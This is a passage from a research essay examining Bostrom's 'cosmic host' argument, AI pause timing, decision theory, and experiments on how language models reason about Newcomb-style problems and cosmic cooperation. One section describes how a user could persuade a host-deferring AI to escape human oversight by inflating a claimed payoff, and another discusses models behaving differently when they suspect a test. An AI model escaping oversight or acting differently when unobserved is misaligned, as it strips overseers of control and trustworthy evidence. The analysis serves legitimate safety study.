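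The host may not control every region. Some places may be too far away, and a simulator may have reasons not to interfere. Bostrom compares such a simulator to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but won't inject their child with a serum that would guarantee it.

The host could still care what happens in such places. It might care about the people there, or one member might want us to behave in a certain way because a second member models our behavior and treats the first accordingly. The host could also influence us indirectly, by basing its actions in places we care about on how it expects us to act.

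### Why its norms might matter to us

Bostrom describes two ways members of the host could come to share norms. They might become alike, for instance because advanced societies with AI advisers tend towards the same values. Or they might start with different values and coordinate, either through contact or by modeling one another's choices. He allows that they might instead be in conflict, but even countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

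His prudential reason for respecting these norms is that the host may affect us or things we care about. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, the draft that introduced the host, Bostrom (2022) compares us to a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior one. The senior manager can't reach the worker directly, but the worker should still pay attention to what the senior manager wants.

He offers several possible moral reasons. Morality might partly consist of cosmic norms. Or we might owe the host ordinary consideration, just as a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment should leave the window open if everyone else asks. And if moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants, the host may know them better than we do, since it knows more about nearly everything else.

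We have no message from the host, so Bostrom has to guess what its norms require. He guesses that we should avoid harming things the host probably cares about, look for cooperation that benefits everyone, secure resources that cosmic norms can later govern, and not insist on having our way. A good citizen could still use some resources for its own purposes, but it wouldn't choose how much influence it deserves. The host might give each civilization one vote, or give more votes to those that are older or control more energy, and we shouldn't insist on whichever rule suits us.

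Bostrom sees two problems with leaving all this to later generations, even though they will know more. They may not be inclined to follow cosmic norms. And some prudential reasons for following those norms may depend on uncertainty that later generations won't have, just as people may agree to fair rules more readily before they know who will benefit.

### Whether the host would want AI soon

Humans have little power beyond Earth's surface, and we know little about what a host would want. A superintelligence could work out the norms better than we can and act on them across a much larger region. Bostrom concludes that the host may want us to build a superintelligence, provided it expects our region to be better with one than without. The host would risk little if the AI were fully aligned with it, because the AI would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist,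 whereas the host could not count on a quarrelsome AI to do so.

Bostrom then asks whether the host would want superintelligence soon. Delay seems unimportant in itself, because a century is negligible on an astronomical timescale. If we are simulated, however, delay could change how much computing the simulation needs. A simulation that ends on a fixed date would need less if superintelligence arrived later, but one that ends when superintelligence arrives would need more because it would run for longer.

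What matters more is the chance that nobody ever builds it. Bostrom thinks most delays would raise that chance, because they leave more time for people to destroy themselves or to become permanently stuck. For example, a regime might use AI to censor dissent so effectively that nothing ever changes again. He compares two six-month pauses:

- A developer about a year ahead of its rivals learns how to build superintelligence and voluntarily waits while it checks its safety measures.
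- Shortly before superintelligence becomes possible, opponents of AI persuade world leaders to ban the running of any advanced AI model.

The developer's pause will probably end on its own because competitors are catching up. The ban may last, because attitudes can harden and the agencies that enforce it can gain power. So the host might tolerate the pause but object to the ban.

Timing could also affect what kind of AI people build, and Bostrom can't tell whether earlier or later is better. More time might allow researchers to solve alignment. But if people build superintelligence earlier, it may have less spare computing power to take over at once, which could make its rise less sudden and easier to manage.

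This uncertainty matters because it can reverse the verdict on a ban. Suppose the host values a good citizen here at 1 and no superintelligence at 0, and that either pause raises the chance that any superintelligence is a good citizen from 50% to 55%. The other figures are also only illustrative:

| | Chance that anyone builds it | Value to the host if a bad citizen is worth 0 | Value if a bad citizen is worth −1 |
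|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 95% | 0.475 | 0 |
| Leader's pause | 94% | 0.517 | 0.094 |
| Global ban | 80% | 0.44 | 0.08 |

The ban is worse than no pause if a bad citizen has no value, but better if a bad citizen does as much harm as a good one does good. As Bostrom acknowledges, his claim that the host would disfavor such delays holds only other things being equal.

Bostrom's preference for brief, late pauses doesn't depend on a host. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counts only the interests of existing people and sets aside simulations and "other arcane considerations". Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to develop the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom told another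 critic that counting only existing people is not the stance he would endorse all things considered. He had planned to analyze timing from an impersonal perspective, concerned with minimizing existential risk, but left that for future work.

### Goals that are easy to satisfy

Bostrom thinks the host may care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about what it wants. Cooperation depends partly on whether the AI's goals are "resource-satiable", meaning that a modest amount of resources achieves most of what it wants. He thinks human goals are resource-satiable, because we would much prefer one guaranteed galaxy to a 1% chance of a hundred.

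An AI with such goals has less reason to fight. Suppose two civilizations dispute 100 galaxies, and the stronger one has a 60% chance of winning them all in a war. If the stronger civilization's utility equals the number of galaxies it gets, its expected utility from fighting is 60, so it would turn down an offer of 50 galaxies unless war would consume enough resources. If its utility is the square root of that number, it expects 0.6 × 10 = 6 from fighting and about 7.1 from accepting, so it would accept even if war would consume none.

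Such goals might be easier to build into an AI than full alignment with human wishes. Riché's proposal to make early AIs want not to colonize space has a similar appeal, but it is meant to keep a misaligned AI from spreading, while Bostrom wants an AI that others can coexist with. If failed alignment usually produces AIs that want unlimited resources, the host would prefer us to solve alignment. But if nearly all failures produced the same goal, and most of the host consisted of AIs with that goal, the host might prefer us to fail.

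An AI aligned with human values won't necessarily be satisfied with limited resources either. A longtermist who adds up welfare across galaxies values the hundredth galaxy as much as the first. An AI built to carry out her values could seek as many resources as one whose only goal was to make paperclips.

This is mainly a reason for the foundation to fund different work within AI safety. Pandemic prevention also serves the host, because a civilization that dies out never builds superintelligence.

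### The ladder of assumptions

A 2026 analysis, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, tests Bostrom's reasoning by arranging what it needs as a ladder, in which each assumption depends on those before it:

1. Rationality: some form of rationality is a useful guide to how superintelligences and aliens behave.
2. Coordination: at least some of their civilizations can coordinate on a large scale.
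3. Preferences: those civilizations have stable preferences about the cosmos at large.
4. Normativity: some of these preferences bind us morally, or give us prudential reasons to comply.
5. Discoverability: a superintelligence could find out what they are.

If each of the five assumptions has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the probability that all five are true is about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. So even if some powerful entity very likely exists, it doesn't follow that anyone should build AI to serve it.

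The analysis gives reasons to doubt every stage of the argument. Evolution fits animals' ways of thinking to their surroundings, so aliens could be very capable without reasoning as we do. The analysis cites the astronomer Charles Lineweaver, who argues that evolution does not tend to produce humanlike intelligence. Advanced civilizations might also hide, or wait billions of years for a colder universe that makes computing more efficient. Others might refuse to influence anyone because they value the variety that develops in isolation. A superintelligence might be unable to establish by reasoning alone that a host exists, and might need evidence from telescopes or physics, as we do.

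Norms could form in three ways, each with a weakness. Civilizations that meet could develop norms through repeated dealings, but these may cover only what each can verify at the border. A powerful civilization could influence others from a distance, if that takes fewer resources than conquering them. Civilizations that never meet could choose the same policy because they reason alike, as in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), but this requires very different minds to make correlated decisions.

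In his 2022 draft, Bostrom argues that cosmic cooperation seems worth some effort if it has even a small chance of working. His example is rescuing a bumblebee that has strayed into the house. This is a good reason for courtesies that take little effort, but it doesn't justify an expensive or dangerous step, such as hurrying to build superintelligence, unless the argument is much stronger than it looks.

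### Norms and domination

The analysis also distinguishes norms from domination. A norm is a standard that several parties recognize, expect one another to follow, and maintain by restraining themselves and responding to violations. It is domination when a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort or risk. By this test, we share no norms with a simulator who can delete us at will and has nothing to fear from us. We might be wise to obey, but Bostrom's comparisons don't show that we ought to. Unlike the passengers on the train, who have said what they want, a simulator has told us nothing and may be keeping us in its power without our consent.

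Bostrom raises a version of this worry. If powerful actors have more say over norms, and morality is a slightly idealized version of those norms, the weak may suffer. He answers that norms can still protect them, perhaps because some powerful actors care, or because one faction needed wide support against another. He adds that "might makes right" could be false even if we had all grown up accepting it, because our word "right" may refer to the norms we actually have.

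That last answer creates a problem for his larger argument. If our actual norms fix what our moral words mean, a host with different norms doesn't automatically change what is right for us. His claim that the host may know more about morality avoids this problem, but only if there are moral truths to know. Even then, powerful entities may enforce norms that reflect their interests instead of what they know.

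### Different demands from simulators and aliens

The members of the host may also want incompatible things. What deference would involve depends on who they are:

| Possible member | When it could affect us | What deference might involve |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators | At any time, unless constrained | Serving a purpose we don't know, perhaps by behaving naturally |
| Aliens we may meet | After contact | Keeping agreements and avoiding threats |
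| Civilizations forever out of reach | Never directly | Giving weight to their values, if our choices correlate |
| A god | At any time, or after death | Following whichever religious teaching is true |
| AI that humanity creates | Once it exists | Obeying preferences that we helped to choose |

A simulator without enough computing power to run a superintelligent civilization would want us never to build a superintelligence, while distant aliens might want us to build a cooperative one. So we can't simply add the two probabilities to support a single policy. The last row gives a circular reason for building anything, since the authority would exist only because we had built it.

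Bostrom partly allows for this. He expects a good citizen to help settle conflicts within the host, and he expects a superintelligence to judge better than we can what each member wants. But someone would have to build the superintelligence first, which is what the simulator in this example wanted to prevent.

There may also be no host yet. If humanity is among the first civilizations, an AI that spreads norms through space might impose our guesses on everyone who comes later.

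### An AI that obeys an imagined authority

An AI that deferred to the host would be deferring to its own beliefs about the host, so anyone who could change those beliefs could control it. If the AI simply compared expected values, a user could do this without proof by making a big enough claim. Suppose a user claims that the host wants the AI to escape human oversight. The AI gives the claim a 1% chance of being true, but believes that escaping would then be worth 1,000 units to the host, against a loss of 1 unit on Earth. The expected gain is 10 units and the loss is 1, so the AI escapes.

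In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) considered giving an AI goals that would make it want to follow the wishes of hypothetical superintelligences elsewhere. He meant this as a fallback in case researchers couldn't give an AI good values directly. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Value porosity* described the idea as a creative use of acausal trade. The scheme included filters for picking out human-friendly superintelligences, since an AI that followed all of them might follow some that were indifferent or hostile to us. These filters would help only if the AI could tell from Earth which ones were friendly.

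*What can we say about the cosmic host* suggests that designers could limit the danger by giving the AI something like a moral parliament, an imagined assembly in which different ethical views have votes. Cosmic norms would start with a small share of the votes and gain more as the AI became more confident that such norms exist and about what they require. With 1% of the votes, their delegates might get the bumblebee rescued, but they couldn't authorize an escape that the others opposed, however large the claimed reward. The safeguard would depend on what evidence could increase their share, because a person or a rival AI able to fake that evidence could still gradually take control.

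## Surveys of experts and experiments on AI models

An AI that gave cosmic norms a few votes in a moral parliament would have to judge how credible the ideas behind them are. People face the same problem, and one approach is to survey specialists. Researchers have also started testing how AI models reason about these ideas. Those tests provide much better evidence about how AI might behave than about whether the ideas are true.

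### What philosophers believe

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited gave their views on at least 50 questions. Four of the questions bear on the arguments here. The percentages include everyone who accepted or leaned towards an answer, and exclude anyone who skipped the question or felt too unfamiliar with it.

| Question | Respondents | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 1,071 | One box 31%, two boxes 39%, other 30% |
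| Sleeping Beauty | About 430 | One-third 28%, one-half 19%, other 53% |
| Quantum mechanics | About 560 | Many-worlds 19%, no rival reading above 22% |
| Are some future AI systems conscious? | About 1,090 | Yes 39%, no 27% |

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake someone once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time, they ask her how likely it is that the coin landed heads, having erased her memory of any earlier waking. SIA leads to one-third, and SSA usually leads to one-half. The question of whether AI can be conscious matters because the simulation argument assumes that simulated people can be.

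Decision theorists are less divided about Newcomb's problem than other philosophers. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of the 48 who answered would take both boxes and 21% would take one. Treated as credences and rescaled to total 100%, those shares would give CDT about 78% and EDT about 22%. With perfect correlation, the evidentialist's wager would then favor EDT once at least four altruists faced the same choice. But people can take one box without accepting EDT, and the share of experts who accept a theory isn't necessarily the probability that it is true.

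Other groups answer differently. In 1974, 483 of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who sent in their opinion would have taken one box. In a 2013 survey of more than a thousand users of LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses these theories, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. Specialists may know better, but they have no record of successful predictions on this question that an outsider could check. Disagreement among specialists is a good reason not to be almost certain of either theory, but it isn't evidence of how strongly our choices correlate with an alien's, which matters at least as much for ECL.

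### What scientists believe about alien life

In *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues (2025) asked astrobiologists whether they agreed with three statements, each that a different kind of extraterrestrial life is *likely* to exist *somewhere in the universe*.

| Kind of life | Response rate | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| At least basic life | 44.6% | 86.6% |
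| Organisms much larger and more complex than bacteria | 36.9% | 67.4% |
| Organisms with cognitive abilities at least equal to ours | 37.9% | 58.2% |

On the last statement, 10.2% disagreed and nearly a third were neutral. The team also put the first statement to scientists in other fields, to check whether astrobiologists are optimistic merely because optimists choose the field. Of the 534 who replied, 88.4% agreed. Physicists and biologists gave similar answers.

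The 58.2% is the share of people who agreed, not a probability. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of intelligent aliens and someone who is certain of them can both agree that such aliens are likely. The words "somewhere in the universe" also make the statement easy to accept. In an infinite universe, even a tiny chance of intelligence on each planet would produce it elsewhere, perhaps trillions of light years away. An astrobiologist could therefore agree with all three statements and still think we are alone in the reachable universe. The survey offers some support for ECL, which only needs intelligent agents to exist somewhere, but almost none for a high recovered share.

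Vickers and colleagues don't think the agreement justifies high confidence, because the evidence behind it is mostly indirect. They settle on "moderate confidence, at least" for basic life. A reviewer objected even to that, arguing that there is effectively no evidence. Vickers and colleagues responded by asking a panel of four people at an astrobiology center to rate the evidence. After about 20 minutes, the panel rated it 7 out of 10, counting indirect evidence.

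Astrobiologists are much more cautious about particular discoveries. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues polled them after two announcements in 2025 for *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*. Only 6.6% agreed that scientists had probably found life on the planet K2-18b, and 15.1% that they had probably found traces of ancient life in a rock on Mars.

The team also converted the answers into average credences of 28% and 41%. Those figures seem high because the conversion counts every neutral answer as a 50% credence. Neutral answers account for half of the 41% for Mars, and some of the people who gave them may have preferred not to speculate.

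### Testing models on Newcomb's problem

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset for testing how language models reason about problems like Newcomb's. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the current version, DTBench, has 407 questions with objectively correct answers. Some ask what evidential decision theory (EDT) would recommend in a given case. A second expert checked every answer. Random guessing would score 40% on these questions. Another 130 questions ask for the model's own view and have no correct answer.

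The 2024 study found that models that did better on the first kind of question were more likely to favor taking one box, as were models that scored higher on general tests of ability. In newer results covering many models, the correlation between skill at decision theory and rejecting CDT is about 0.8. The correlation is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's.

More capable models are more likely to reject CDT, perhaps because smarter reasoners discover that it is wrong. But among Anthropic's flagship models, rejecting CDT correlates just as closely with release date, so anything else that changed steadily from one model to the next could also explain the trend. Newer models may have trained on more text from LessWrong, for instance. Or all models may lean equally towards EDT, and the more capable ones are just better at working out what it recommends. When the researchers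 compared models with similar skill on a particular scenario, general ability still predicted the models' attitudes, which counts against that last explanation.

The attitude questions are also imperfect. In one of them, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to follow CDT more than EDT, and the model is asked whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as a CDT answer. Cooper points out that a model could say no for reasons unrelated to decision theory, and that questions like this probably made the model's EDT score too low.

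Most of the questions don't distinguish EDT from functional decision theory (FDT) either. FDT tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Both theories recommend taking one box and cooperating with a copy, but FDT ignores correlations that don't run through the agent's reasoning, such as the one between chewing gum and throat abscesses, which a simple version of EDT takes into account.

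An informal check in early 2026, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, tested seven models from different companies on Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty. All seven took one box and answered one-third. Six also answered a problem much like the chewing-gum case, and all six chose the act that a simple version of EDT rejects. Together, these answers fit FDT best.

The models were less consistent when the million dollars was reduced to $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff under EDT is about $991 for taking one box and $1,010 for taking both, so EDT recommends taking both, as CDT does. DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4 each calculated these figures, but only DeepSeek switched to taking both boxes, while Grok still took one.

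Wording can also change the answer. In one test, Claude Fable took two boxes when asked in the ordinary way, but one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think. In another, Claude Fable 5 named FDT as the correct theory 100 times out of 100. A model's ordinary answer may therefore partly reflect deference to philosophers, and it doesn't necessarily match the theory the model names as correct.

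### Playing against a similar player

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how models act when told how similar another player is to them. They gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and a similarity score between 0% and 100%, and repeated each case ten times. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected.

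Six of the nine models went from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change coming well before 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often treating the other player's choice as fixed, as causal decision theory does. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated seven times out of ten at 80% similarity but stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout the range.

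How likely the other player must be to choose as you do before you should cooperate depends on what a dissimilar player would do. Suppose each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. Let *b* be the chance that the other player is similar enough to make the same choice as you. Cooperating is then worth *b* − (1 − *b*), or 2*b* − 1, points on average. If a dissimilar player always defects, defecting is worth nothing, so you should cooperate when *b* is above 50%. If a dissimilar player does the opposite of what you do, defecting is worth 2(1 − *b*), so *b* has to be above 75%. Most models made the first assumption, but a few made the second.

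Several of the findings are discouraging for ECL:

- Cooperation became much harder to achieve with more than two players, whereas ECL involves enormous numbers of them.
- Gemini and Claude models responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. Three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.
- Models that read one another's reasoning consistently judged themselves to be very similar. An AI deciding whether to cooperate with distant aliens would have to judge the similarity itself, with nobody to correct it.

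The models mostly explained their cooperation as the best way to increase their own score, and rarely mentioned the players' combined score. This is how Oesterheld's argument is supposed to work. But the two players in these games had the same kind of goal, so the results don't show whether a model would expect its choices to correlate with those of an agent with different values.

### Training a model towards CDT

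The proposal on Manifund predicted that training AI systems together would often push them towards CDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes a first test of this prediction. RL, or reinforcement learning, strengthens whatever behavior earns higher scores. The experiment used the payoffs in the example above, and the model, Kimi K2.6, was told that it was playing against a copy of itself.

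For each problem, Kimi produced 16 answers, which were matched against each other, and the training rewarded those that scored above the group's average. If 12 of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator meets 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors and averages 0.47 points. Each defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 other defectors and averages 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so the training encourages defection. Eventually almost all of the answers defect and score nothing, although each would have scored 1 if they had all cooperated.

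After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The change didn't appear under every wording. Before training, Kimi never answered that cooperating with a copy is irrational, and afterwards it did so 18 times out of 20. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma, it answered no every time before and after training.

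The experimenters designed the setup to make the effect easy to produce, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. They think it very unlikely that companies will train models on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma, and they acknowledge that further training might easily reverse the effect. Still, the result somewhat supports the worry that a company could unintentionally change an AI's decision theory. It also makes agreement among AI models weaker evidence that any theory is correct, since seventy steps of training can shift that agreement.

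### Constitutions that endorse cosmic cooperation

*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a project whose results appeared in March 2026, tried to change models' priorities through prompts alone. It used AI models to write constitutions, which state the values an AI should follow. Six imagined delegates, including a Kantian, a consequentialist and one who spoke for Bostrom's cosmic host, proposed changes to a list of 37 clauses. One resulting constitution gave the host 90% credence and another gave it 10%.

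The models then read a constitution and chose between options in 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and myth. In each scenario, one option favored human welfare, another reduced suffering, and a third followed the host's supposed preferences. Most models went through the scenarios three times.

Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's option 18% of the time. The 90% constitution raised this to 35%, and the 10% constitution lowered it by 15 points. A further constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare and kept only policy-level reasoning, which asks what rule similar agents should all follow. Its effect was larger:

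| Model | Change with the 90% constitution | Change with policy-level reasoning only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 points | +25 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 points | +26 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, instruction version | +7 points | +20 points |

The 90% constitution pushed different models in different directions. Claude Opus 4.6 moved only 3 points towards the host. Claude Opus 4.5 moved 4, but its choices for human welfare fell by 18 points and those for reducing suffering rose by 15.

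The researcher behind the project suggests that Gemini responds to the structure of the reasoning and not just to talk of aliens. A test with 81 of the attitude questions partly supports this, since the 90% constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro 29 points towards EDT. But accepting EDT and siding with the host are evidently separable, since Claude Opus 4.5 moved 12 points towards EDT while hardly moving towards the host, and the instruction version of OLMo moved towards the host and away from EDT.

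The larger effect in the last column may also have a simpler explanation. The 90% constitution gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, and the other constitution had no such rule. In one scenario, the host's option meant tolerating the intense suffering of trillions of simulated beings, and several models that had chosen that option without a constitution rejected it after reading the 90% one. Removing the rule, along with the clauses on human welfare, could have made the host's option more attractive regardless of what the models thought about decision theory. A fairer comparison would change only the decision theory. Another useful check, which the researcher proposes, is to test a constitution of similar length whose reasoning has been subtly scrambled.

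The samples are also small. If a model usually gives the same answer each time it sees a scenario, three runs add little information, and the experiment effectively has 30 data points. Gemini 3 Pro's 17-point change then amounts to about five scenarios, and Opus 4.6's 3-point change to one. Gemini also misread its instructions in a separate group discussion. It kept describing the 10% constitution as expressing about 90% credence, even after other models quoted the text to it.

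A prompt specifies which values a model should apply in one conversation, while training changes the model itself. Opus 4.6 might resist a constitution in a prompt because its earlier training is strong, but still change if Anthropic trained it on that constitution. Any change a prompt makes in Gemini could also be temporary, since the next prompt might undo it. These results don't show that anyone could build a lasting commitment to cosmic cooperation into an AI, or that a superintelligence would keep one.

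### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic capture depends on an AI suspecting that its surroundings aren't real. Current models have an ordinary reason to suspect this, because developers often test them in artificial situations. Anthropic investigated "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested, when it assessed Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would be a problem for developers, but Matolcsi's bargain relies on that kind of AI. A suspicious AI may hold back if it thinks that someone will reward restraint, but it may attack real computers more freely if it mistakes them for part of a harmless exercise. Spotting an artificial test is much easier than concluding that the whole physical world might be a simulation, so a model that recognizes tests may never consider that possibility.

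## How much weight speculative arguments should get

Surveys and experiments can show who believes a cosmic argument and how AI models respond to it, but a donor still has to decide how much weight to give it. The argument may be unsound. Even if it is sound, it may be unclear which actions it supports, or it may clearly support an action that nobody can take now.

Even if a speculative argument is right, it can be unclear how to act on it. Buhler accepts the theory behind ECL but doubts that a person can find out what her distant counterparts value, so he thinks that by default she should do what she would have done anyway. Similarly, even if there is a real danger that simulators will shut us down, it is unclear how we should respond. Simulators short of computing power would want us never to build superintelligence, while Bostrom's cosmic host might want us to build it soon.

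### What each doubt does to the value of acting

Suppose an ordinary project does 1 unit of good for certain. A speculative argument has a probability *p* of being sound. If it is sound, a project based on it makes a difference of *S* units, which is good with probability *q* and equally bad otherwise. If it is unsound, the project achieves nothing. The project's expected value is

*p* × (*qS* − (1 − *q*)*S*) = *p*(2*q* − 1)*S*.

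With *p* at 10% and *S* at 100, the results are:

| Chance that we have the direction right | Expected value | Expected value if only a tenth of the effect is within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 51% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 55% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 8 | 0.8 |

The speculative project is better than the ordinary one only if it has a greater than 55% chance of pushing in the right direction. If only a tenth of the effect is achievable, the speculative project can at best match the ordinary one, even if the direction is certain.

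Raising confidence in the argument's direction from 51% to 60% multiplies the project's expected value by ten, as does raising the probability that the argument is sound from 10% to 100%. A donor may therefore learn more by studying which way an argument points than by trying to settle whether it is sound.

Research can also be worthwhile when acting on the argument is not. With a 50% chance of having the right direction, acting has an expected value of zero. But if someone discovered the right direction and could act on it, the expected gain would be 10% of 100, or 10 units. A study with a one in ten chance of making that discovery is therefore worth 1 unit, as much as the ordinary project.

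### Which arguments involve tiny probabilities

People sometimes dismiss all cosmic arguments as bets on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. Several of them are nothing of the kind:

| Argument | What it depends on | Is the probability tiny? |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity lives in a simulation | A chance of about 20% according to Bostrom, or 25% according to Chalmers | No |
| Others would use the space we leave | Riché expects them to use 64% to 84% of it | No |
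| Distant agents cooperate if we do | Many small influences that add up | No, if the correlations exist |
| With infinitely many agents, the evidentialist's wager favors EDT | Any credence in EDT above zero | It can be |
| Humanity creates or reaches something infinite | New physics, or a way out of a simulation | Probably |
| A $100 donation to AI safety averts a catastrophe | Greaves and MacAskill's estimates | Yes, about one in a trillion |

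The last row is an ordinary longtermist argument. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. At that rate, $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. An individual donor who objects to tiny probabilities therefore has more reason to object to longtermism than to the simulation argument.

According to Carlsmith, Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their case might fail. One of their replies is that the probabilities may not be too small when a whole society is deciding. Carlsmith finds this unsatisfying, partly because effective altruists usually reason about individual choices. He also knows of no principled way to separate small probabilities we should respect, such as those that justify wearing a seat belt, from those we may ignore.

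### Pascal's mugging and the case for fanaticism

In "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon, so he asks Pascal for his wallet in return for a fantastic reward the next day. Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger will keep his word. If the mugger promises a quintillion happy days, the expected gain is a thousand happy days, and Pascal should pay. If Pascal were more skeptical, the mugger would just promise more. Pascal can justify refusing if his doubts grow at least as fast as the promises, but it is hard to say why they always should.

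The mugging is a case against fanaticism, the view that a large enough payoff can outweigh any odds against it. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts that the view is counterintuitive but argues that the alternatives are worse. Its main example is a choice between two ways to donate $2,000. One charity will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other does research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that should be common in the far future. This research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Fanaticism favors the research even if that chance is one in 10^100.

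Wilkinson doesn't trust the intuition that this must be wrong, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that maximizing expected value works out well only over many repetitions, and each of us lives only once. Wilkinson answers that this matters less in ethics, because many people make moral choices and some of their gambles will succeed. But if each gamble has a one in 10^100 chance, a success is likely only if a vast number of people gamble. Wilkinson thinks the world plausibly contains infinitely many such people, so his answer itself relies on a large world.

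He also offers a more formal argument. Suppose someone thinks that saving a thousand lives for certain is better than a one in a billion chance of any payoff, however large. She then has to say whether the gamble could ever be better than saving one life for certain.

- If it could, her ranking changes when she multiplies every outcome by a thousand, although the two choices have the same structure.
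- If it couldn't, and the same holds for any certain benefit, however trivial, there must be two almost equal probabilities somewhere between one in a billion and 1 where she prefers a trivial benefit at the higher one to an astronomical benefit at the lower one.

Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than fanaticism.

### Why every policy has a cost

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every policy on tiny probabilities has serious problems. In the paper's example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is worth ten times as many years but is 0.1% less likely to work. Each time she accepts, he makes the same offer again.

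| Exchanges accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each exchange looks good, but after 50,000 of them she will almost certainly die that night. There are only three ways to respond. On a reckless theory, she should accept every exchange. On a timid theory, she should refuse some exchange, however much the devil offers for a tiny loss of probability. The third response is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. Someone with those preferences could pay for each exchange and then pay again to get her first ticket back.

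Reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above every certain finite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who gives such a theory even a little credence, and handles moral uncertainty by maximizing expected value, has to act recklessly too. One way to resist this is to give theories votes in a moral parliament.

One objection to timid theories is that they could make what we should do on Earth depend on galaxies we can never affect. The simplest kind puts an upper limit on value. Suppose the value of good lives can never exceed 100, and every trillion lives closes half of the remaining gap. If nobody else exists, our first trillion lives add 50. If distant galaxies already contain ten trillion, those same lives add only about 0.05. Someone who rejects fanaticism by limiting value could therefore need to know more about the cosmos than a fanatic does.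 Wilkinson makes the same objection with ancient Egypt, since it seems absurd that a donor should study its history before choosing a charity.

Another timid approach ignores any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. This fails because we can divide any prospect into finer outcomes until each is too improbable to count. For example, we can divide a 50% chance of ten happy years into chances of countless slightly different decades. Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version that ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes of a gamble, except to break ties. With a threshold of 1%, however, it implies that saving one life for certain is better than a 0.9% chance of saving a billion.

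In the working paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that the case for longtermism holds even if we discount small probabilities.

### Cluelessness

Even someone who knew how to treat tiny probabilities might have no idea whether an act does more good than harm on balance. In 2016, Hilary Greaves distinguished two forms of this problem. In the simpler form, we have no more reason to expect a good effect than a bad one. Leaving home a minute late could change who meets whom, and so who is born centuries from now, but it seems as likely to prevent a tyrant's birth as to cause one, so we can ignore the possibility. The problem is harder when we have real reasons on both sides and can't weigh them. Saving children from malaria may affect population, economic growth and the number of farmed animals, and the arguments about each effect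 conflict.

Andreas Mogensen developed the harder form in "Maximal Cluelessness" (2021). He argues that effective altruists' usual rankings of causes are not justified if several sets of probabilities are reasonable and we may choose any option unless another is better under every set.

DiGiovanni adds possibilities that nobody has conceived. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sums up an argument that he set out in a series of essays the year before:

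1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rate it higher.
2. If our picture of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
3. Our picture is that coarse for every pair of acts, partly because many possible consequences have never occurred to us.

We therefore can't justify preferring any act to any other on impartial grounds, but other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us.

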